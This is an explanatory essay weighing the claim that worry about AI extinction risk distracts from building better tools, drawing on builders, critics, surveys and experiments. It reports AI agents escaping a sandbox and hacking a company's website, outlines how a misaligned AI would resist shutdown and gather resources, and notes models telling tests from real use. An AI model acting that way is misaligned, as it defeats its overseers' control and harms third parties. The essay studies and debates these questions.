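# Is Worry About Existential Risk from AI a Distraction from Building Better Tools?

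## What is the dispute about?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could one day wipe out humanity. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others in the field think attention to existential risk from AI is a distraction because it takes effort away from something more useful, which for many builders is better AI. Defenders of the worry answer that some failures are irreversible, so research and rules have to exist before powerful systems reach large numbers of users or take over work that much else depends on.

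The dispute predates today's chatbots. In 2014 and 2015, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates brought the idea of machines that outwit humanity to a wide public, as Robert Hart recounted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told other governments that building, not hand-wringing about safety, would win the AI future. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, scientists there and at its rival OpenAI backed him, while a top Pentagon official rejected his warning, as Constantin reported in *The AI extinction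 warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence of 22 words. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree to it. The signers asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, but did not specify how extinction would happen or how to prevent it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it with the names of over 100 professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' names drew much of the press coverage and suspicion. Some critics suspected that the executives were calling their own technology deadly for public relations, others that they wanted to shape the rules in their companies' favour. Dan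 Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said at the time that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. The charge that worry about extinction is a distraction, and this standard reply to it, have hardly changed since.

### Existential risk and the two routes to it

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly (intensity). He called harm "terminal" if it kills its targets or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would end intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a decade under a Nazi-style empire, because humanity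 could eventually recover from either. Bostrom also counted a risk as real if the people facing it could not rule it out with what they knew at the time. The first atomic explosion qualified because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this later proved physically impossible.

Few people who argue about AI keep to this definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, usually with extinction in mind. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject.) The distinction matters because an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could learn from it, so the argument that there are no second chances would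 not fully apply.

One way AI could lead to the worst outcome is by giving someone who wants to kill on an enormous scale, or who is careless with dangerous research, the help that used to require a team of specialists. Biological and chemical weapons cause the most concern. Swoboda and colleagues argue that AI could add to the danger by helping to design agents worse than the known ones, and by spreading expert knowledge to more people while the price of made-to-order genes falls. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any existing weapon. Turning a design into a weapon still takes much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says it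 is uncertain how much the need for materials still limits attackers. But several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons.

The other route does not require anyone to intend harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and the fear is that a capable enough misaligned system would escape human control. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning in steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a slightly wrong goal, much as King Midas's wish turned even his food to gold. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources, so the system will probably seek both, an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. If it can also improve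 its own design, each improvement may make the next one easier, until it overtakes human intelligence fairly quickly. When its makers notice the problem and try to shut it down or change its goal, it resists, and by then it plans better than they do. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. People dispute every step. The danger depends largely on whether the system becomes stronger than its makers, since they can correct a misaligned system as long as it stays weaker than they are.

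### Risk work and better tools

Risk work is everything people do about existential risk from AI, and it varies widely. The technical part resembles engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, starts with risk assessment, which includes testing AI systems and estimating the risk of losing control. It then covers ways to specify what a system is for, build it, and verify that it works as specified. Some of this research aims at alignment, which means giving a system the intended goals, and some aims at control, which means keeping a system in check even if its goals are wrong. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also contain an unaligned one, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic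 General-Purpose AI*.

Companies do some of the work themselves. In 2025 twelve of them published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more powerful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a few governments have begun to turn such voluntary practices into law. The more public work includes policy institutes, books like Bostrom's, conferences, government summits on AI, and protest campaigns. These activities require very different resources. A book takes a few years of one philosopher's time, whereas a serious test of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes engineers and computing power that a company could have put into its next product. Whether the books are useful is a separate question from whether the tests are.

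"Better tools" is no more precise. It can mean more capable tools, which can do harder things such as proving theorems, writing larger programs or running a laboratory procedure. It can also mean more reliable tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Documented failures include invented precedents in legal briefs and, in one study, potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy had roughly this problem in mind when he worried about machines with too little intelligence for their jobs. Finally, "better" can mean more useful to ordinary people, whatever the tools' benchmark scores. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, does what Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* describes as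 "community-rooted research", which is very different from competing to build the largest model.

The argument depends on what a critic means by "better" tools. More capable models may bring both routes to catastrophe closer, in which case moving effort from risk work to capability reduces protection and increases the hazard. If "better" means more reliable, the conflict could be smaller. A reliable system does what people intend, while an aligned system pursues the goals they intend. Reliability concerns competence and alignment concerns aims, but engineers working on either will often be trying to fix the same misbehaviour, so moving staff between them could be a small change. Usefulness to ordinary people has no fixed relation to risk. A modest program for a village clinic poses no existential risk, and a very powerful assistant, which might pose one, could also be useful to everybody.

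### Two versions of the claim

People often confuse two versions of the distraction claim. In the tools version, worry about existential risk distracts from building better AI. In the present-harms version, it distracts from work on harms AI already causes, such as bias, fraud and surveillance. The philosopher Luciano Floridi was making the present-harms complaint when he called talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting". Hart's examples of what it distracts from include software that wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders twice as often as others.

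Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the present-harms version of the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its main premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for systems that do not exist yet. Its conclusion is that such talk therefore distracts from the real harm AI causes today.

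That list doesn't include a shortage of good engineering, and its item about investment contradicts the tools version. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs, has complained that doom-laden talk scares people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. Other critics blame the same warnings for drawing money into AI, and the two groups can't both be right about the same money.

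Huang is an example of someone who holds only the tools version, since his complaint does not involve bias or surveillance. Gebru holds only the other version. According to the summary of her interview in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she considers claims of existential risk overblown and thinks company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. But she does not want the effort to go into a bigger industry. She told Gil Duran in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) that the data centres behind today's AI are not really necessary. Her institute does study tools, so she might accept a version of the tools argument in which "better" meant small, local and cheap, though this would differ from Huang's. The two versions disagree about who is harmed by the distraction, so they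 need separate evidence. A finding that headlines about extinction do not reduce public concern about bias would count against Gebru's version but have no bearing on whether good engineers are in the wrong jobs.

### What the tools version depends on

Whether the tools version is true depends more on facts than on anyone's attitude to technology. It can be true only if the resources in question are scarce and transferable. At least one of three other things must also be true: risk work yields little, the danger is slight or remote, or builders can learn safety as they go.

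The scarcity argument concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, people or time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the present-harms version of this argument, that more urgent harms should come first, especially now that researchers have fewer resources. But some resources are easier to redirect than others. A machine-learning engineer can switch from testing models to improving them in a week. A donor who gives only to prevent extinction would probably not pay for a better spreadsheet assistant instead, and few moral philosophers have the skills to work in chip manufacturing. Researchers can look in budgets and surveys for crowding out, where a rise in one concern or activity causes a fall in another, but they cannot infer it merely because both activities exist.

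The dispute also depends on what risk work produces. Risk work that produces nothing is worse than almost any other use of the effort, even if the danger is grave. But if it produces methods that builders adopt in ordinary products, some of that effort also improves tools, and the choice between the two is less stark than either side makes it sound.

Some experts give high but very uncertain estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Hinton has put it at 10 to 20 per cent, Musk has put it as high as 20, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects these figures and adds that in AI labs such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures are personal judgements, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. The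 roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, has compared the fear to seeing better combustion engines and expecting warp drives.

The experimental evidence doesn't clearly support either side. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The main weakness was artificial test conditions, and no study scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The newest systems covered date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago at the present pace of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios, but that finding may also be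 out of date. How soon the danger might arrive matters as much as how large it is, because early work on a distant danger may concern machines that nobody ends up building.

People have made most technology safe by learning from its use. Bostrom objects that this habit comes from disasters that happened many times and left survivors, such as epidemics, earthquakes and car crashes, whereas an existential disaster would leave nobody to apply the lesson. He is plainly right about the final disaster, but people might learn enough from smaller failures first, and some security specialists think this is already happening. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that recent break-ins by AI models have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable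 place to start, though he conceded that alignment looks much harder than his own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while a government that waits for conclusive data may not get it until an accident happens. Testing before release only partly solves this problem, because laboratory results do not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

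## Why do some builders say better tools would do more good than warnings?

The claim that worry about existential risk distracts from building better tools comes largely from people who have spent their careers building AI or the machines it runs on. Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, responded to the first wave of public alarm in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax, called worry about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time", and urged his field to get on with inventing better and smarter AI.

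Brooks drew his reasons from his own products. A Roomba that detects dirt rattling in its suction system circles the spot until the noise fades, but it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. The image-recognition programs of the time could label a cat without understanding what a cat was, and they had no goals. Brooks argued that to set out to harm people, a machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of humans, and hands or other tools that could outperform human ones. He thought each of these was harder than getting a winged machine to land on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. Faster computers alone would not provide them, he argued, so malevolent AI was probably centuries away. Meanwhile, he expected each improvement in robots to bring benefits in homes,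 farms and hospitals.

Alan Bundy argued in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the focus on superhuman intelligence was obscuring a real threat from machines that were too dumb. People who see a program beat a world-class Go player tend to assume it must be clever in other ways too, he wrote, so they trust such machines with work they can't do. A medical system, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it isn't able to diagnose. Bundy's remedy was better engineering. He said AI systems should carry a model of their own limits, warn users when a task falls outside them, and explain their reasoning in terms users can follow. Software engineers should also find ways to verify systems whose behaviour is open-ended.

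Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. In June 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark along with LeCun's advice about unsafe designs: "you just don't build it". In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise, and that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning.

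Jensen Huang said on a podcast that, with 90 per cent of the messaging about the end of the world, the industry was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer, more productive and more useful. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* also quotes him asking why others in the industry were urging governments to write regulations that would "suffocate startups". In September 2026 he called existential fears a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science", according to Ruberry (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*.

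Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, made a broader complaint soon afterwards. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that society needs to talk about far-fetched things from time to time, but that talk of superintelligence does great harm to technological development when it becomes the dominant subject.

### The argument as four premises

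None of these people wrote the case out as a formal argument. Put together, their remarks give something like this:

1. Extinction from AI is a remote danger, because nobody is close to building a machine that could cause it.
2. AI is a tool without aims of its own, so the failures to expect are those of a tool that works badly.
3. Safety is a part of good engineering, so people who build better AI also make it safer.
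4. Warnings of extinction slow that engineering by costing it money, talent or public support.

The conclusion is that the effort now spent on warnings would do more good if it went into building better AI.

Brooks argued that the danger is remote and that AI has no aims, while Huang puts most weight on engineering and investment. If the danger is remote and engineers will deal with it anyway, warnings are useless but may do no harm. To argue that warnings are dangerous, builders must also claim that they slow the engineering.

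But if safety is part of good engineering, so are testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour and training it to keep to the goals its makers intended. The argument therefore gives no reason to cut technical work on risk, and applies at most to the books, conferences and campaigns that warn about AI.

### How remote is the danger?

Brooks wrote in 2014 that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, and that robots using it would probably not be aware of people in any serious way. Twelve years later, this forecast already looks too low for software. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) recounted how, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents may have lacked some things a lizard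 has, but they pursued an objective through a stranger's computer system, which no lizard can do.

Brooks's argument has held up better on the physical world. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, a Google executive, LeCun says current AI does not come close to animals at planning or understanding its physical surroundings, and that the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it does. But Brooks's list of requirements allowed for "other tools" in place of hands, and a program that can write code and access the internet already has some of those.

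Brooks also relied on a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and both tended to expect it within 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and people are just guessing. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who is sure about 2030, but it is just as much a reason to doubt his own estimate of a few hundred years.

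Bundy expected AI to remain a collection of specialized systems. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the self-driving car that won a famous race in 2007 could only drive. He thought the areas of competence would gradually widen, but did not foresee a single model that could translate, write sonnets and predict political events. Today's leading models do all three, and those best at one are usually best at the others, often without special training for them.

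That observation comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who was arguing with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He began with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

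Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that progress will level off one day, but that nobody has a convincing reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had discussed an AI that failed to say how many trophies are on a table when someone puts down two and then adds one, and Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such mistakes. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

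Alexander is right about the trend. Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a machine that reasons very well about biology still has to find out whether its designs work in living tissue. The need for experiments could slow a takeover, and it counts against scenarios in which a machine takes over overnight by reasoning alone. It is less reassuring if people are willing to run the experiments for the machine, or if the machine can order them itself.

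In November, Pinker (2026) turned to the forecasts. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* singled out *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander had co-written the year before. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that the co-authors had called 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, and that 2027 was now about six weeks away. This criticism is a little unfair, because their median dates were later and the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030. Pinker has a stronger complaint about Alexander's odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He called such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) praised in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

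Many AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted the field to give safety research more priority. The worry therefore extends well beyond companies with something to sell, but the survey can't establish that it is correct, since it only adds up personal judgements of the kind Pinker distrusts. Not all experts share the worry. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no concerns at all about human extinction.

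Some builders object that nobody could ever prove the pessimists wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They found no standard argument for doom to answer and no single text that its believers share. This is a reasonable complaint about the prediction of extinction, which only extinction could confirm. But the sceptics also predicted what AI would be able to do, and readers can check those predictions. Brooks, Bundy and Pinker all guessed too low. Their errors do not make catastrophe likely, but the premise that it is "remote" is much less secure than it was in 2014.

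### Does a tool have aims?

LeCun draws on biology to argue that intelligent machines need not want to dominate. He told TIME that this desire belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that evolution gave it to humans. Orangutans are clever but solitary, and they don't want to rule anybody. Even among people, the most intelligent are mostly not the ones who want to lead. LeCun told Manyika that "we will still be their boss," and he expects scientists to direct AI systems for a long time as a supervisor directs doctoral students, some of whom are smarter than the supervisor.

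He is probably right that a machine would not inherit an ape's ambitions, but the usual account of misalignment requires only that it have a goal. An assistant gets a goal when its boss tells it what to work on, and it gets the wrong one if the boss phrases the instruction badly.

Huang concedes more here than LeCun does. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, reported in Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), he described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Software that needs such instructions, unlike a hammer, has an objective, even if people supplied it, and may try ways of reaching it that they would forbid. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues graded leave open whether it would go as far as resisting its makers.

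A machine can also threaten humanity without having aims. Bundy's example was the Reagan administration's 1983 proposal to shoot down Soviet missiles from space with powerful lasers. The system would have had seconds to react, so no human could have checked its decisions. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and only the people supervising them had prevented retaliation. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result of automating the decision was a false alarm that would start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. British defence scientists told his group that they agreed, and the US government later made the project more sensible.

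Bundy told this story to show what happens when people overestimate dumb machines, but it is also evidence against the distraction claim. He and his colleagues were warning about a catastrophe that had not happened, from a system that nobody had built, and he thinks they were right to do so. More work on better lasers would not have helped. It's hard to know how much their arguments influenced the change of plan, but Bundy counts the episode as a success for people who spoke up early.

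### Is safety just good engineering?

One of the two points LeCun makes with the jet engine is about timing, that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. This was more persuasive when advanced AI was hypothetical than it is now that companies run AI agents every day. LeCun can reply that today's language models are, as he told TIME, an off-ramp on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. If so, some of the work on making them safe may be useless for whatever comes next. Yet he hasn't waited for truly intelligent machines to exist before working on their risks. In the same interview, he said he had thought for years about how to make a superintelligent system safe, and proposed building in objectives so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He thought writing those guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

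He also argues that safety comes from repeated refinement. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that getting things slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but says it will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry survived those crashes and learned from them, but this does not answer Bostrom's objection that an existential disaster would leave nobody to learn.

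LeCun argues that the worst mistake won't come without warning. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Gradual progress would help, but only if people use the time to set those standards, which many of the people he disagrees with are asking for.

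Another difficulty is that engineers who can build something safely don't always do so. In a comment quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed that year's escapes by AI agents on leaky sandboxes. He may well be right about the cause. If he is, some of the best-funded engineers in the world made elementary mistakes, and anyone who relies on good engineering for safety has to explain why good engineers made them.

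#### What Huang would have the labs do

Huang calls for discipline from AI companies, and he is stricter about it than his reputation suggests. He told Klein that the OpenAI incident had exposed two engineering problems, poor containment and poor alignment. He said that a company should not ship a product that isn't ready, and that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If labs say they can't contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". In October he told Nolan and a colleague at Fortune that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents from AI, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the world might have to live with some. Huang's model was the web browser. Clicking on a bad website could infect a computer until browsers began to run each site in isolation.

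He also told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He expects the labs' ratio to flip and the computing power used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. That shift would move far more effort out of building more capable AI than any conference or book has. So Huang sees a better tool largely as a better-tested one, and he objects to predictions of doom and the rules that might follow from them.

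Klein objected that this leaves the labs to police themselves. He cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees said that competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. Huang didn't believe this and said that no one was pushing the labs to ship untested products. This is a factual disagreement about incentives, which the employees are better placed to judge because they work at the labs. Huang did agree with parts of their letter, including its support for third-party safety auditors.

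His view of regulation is harder to reconcile with his other views. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that he said at a G20 event in September that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. But a government that wants no incidents has to act before the first one, when the harm is still hypothetical. An auditor who examines a model before release is also looking for hypothetical harm.

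#### What survives of Bundy's point

Bundy was wrong about how narrow AI would stay, but the fault he most wanted to fix remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions AI systems inventing legal precedents and giving harmful medical answers, which are failures of the kind he described.

LeCun saw the same unevenness in early 2026. He told Manyika that a system that seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look "totally stupid" because its training missed one version of a question. Experts can correct a model's answers to common questions, but others always remain, and the cost rises as they try to cover more. He also thinks future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which is close to what Bundy asked for.

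Bundy's improvements are clearly worth making, and a user who asks about a drug dose would benefit from them today. But neither he nor LeCun shows that talk of extinction is delaying them, and the obstacle LeCun describes is the cost of training.

### Do warnings slow the engineering?

Pinker makes a milder version of the charge. He accepts that the dangers of AI are real but thinks that "doomerism may be counterproductive", and in his November essay he promises to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom. On this view, people can work on safeguards without predicting the end of humanity, and the predictions may get in the way. One reason he gave in earlier writing is that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He also warned that too much talk of catastrophe might help bring one about.

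*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) answers the second of these worries with Pinker's own example of nuclear weapons. He considers them a serious problem and presumably wouldn't want people to stop discussing them. Stirring up fear of one nuclear power could start an arms race, while talk of gradual disarmament should not, and people could make the same distinction when discussing AI. The reply is persuasive because it recognizes that a warning's effect depends on the action proposed.

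Pinker and Alexander may also differ little in practice. In a satirical piece, Robbins says that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. If so, Alexander's gloomier forecast has not led him to support policies that would stop anyone from building better tools.

Huang's claim about investment is more specific, but there is little evidence for it. In the remarks that Gizmodo quotes, he doesn't name any investor who stayed away or any safety project that went unfunded. Gizmodo also objects that he never explained how more spending on AI infrastructure would make anyone safer. The warnings and the AI boom have grown at the same time, and Huang's fortune rose by nearly $100 billion within a couple of years of the boom's start. In mid-October 2026, when Jordan thought doom had already become the dominant subject, Nvidia was preparing to announce $2 billion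 of new investments in Europe on top of the $8 billion it had already committed.

None of this proves Huang wrong, because investment might have grown faster without the warnings. To find out, researchers would have to compare funding before and after prominent warnings and separate the effect of the warnings from those of interest rates, new models and accidents. They would also have to track money for testing and security separately, since that is the investment Huang says the public is losing. He told Klein that alarmism was also losing the industry local support. That is a more plausible way for warnings to do harm, because a hostile town can block a project that investors are happy to fund.

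Huang has an obvious interest in the answer. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development runs at full speed, and Nolan notes that Huang's campaign for open models in Europe also helps Nvidia, because the developers of those models still have to buy hardware. But Huang would also profit from caution. A tenfold increase in evaluation would require many chips, and in late September Nvidia launched a safety platform that isolates AI agents and stops those that try to leave their boundaries. Nvidia said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Huang's interest is a reason to ask him for figures showing that warnings drive investors away, and so far he has not supplied any.

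## Does worry about extinction crowd out other AI problems?

Researchers have tested the claim that worry about extinction distracts from AI's present harms far more thoroughly than Huang's claim about investment. They have run experiments on newspaper readers, reviewed laws and grants, and mapped who writes papers with whom. Most of their findings count against the present-harms claim. But they know much more about what individuals worry about than about how governments and funders choose their priorities.

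### From four effects to a distraction

In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). They argued that such talk speeds up a race between nations and leaves a narrow group of executives in charge of the debate. Swoboda and colleagues turned this and similar complaints into an argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction affects investment, executives' influence, companies' public messages and legislation. The second is that talk with those effects distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

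Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and frightened people. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates and could distract from present harms by lobbying for self-regulation. But they deny that talk of extinction gave executives this influence. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing down the dangers.

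They found little sign in 2024 that companies were steering the public towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's staff agreements discouraged them from reporting safety risks, which is odd conduct for a company that supposedly wants everyone to talk about those risks. As for laws, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. (He signed a milder law on such models a year later.)

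The evidence about companies is out of date. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, reported that in September 2026 Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development, saying that AI might threaten humanity. It is now hard to maintain that AI companies do not talk about future risks. Swoboda and colleagues also set the critics too hard a task, because their version of the argument requires all four effects when a critic needs only one of them to occur.

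Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. As readers might therefore expect, the paper mostly sides with people who worry about extinction, but it concedes that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. For instance, people concerned with present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while people concerned with extinction might think this does nothing to reduce the risk they worry about.

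### What extinction headlines do to readers

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the results that suit them afterwards.

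Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of a story. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

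The table shows how much people's ratings changed after reading extinction headlines, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
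| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the last four rows should be negative, but only one figure is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. This warrants some caution, but the effect did not reappear in the larger third study, where all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do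 so.

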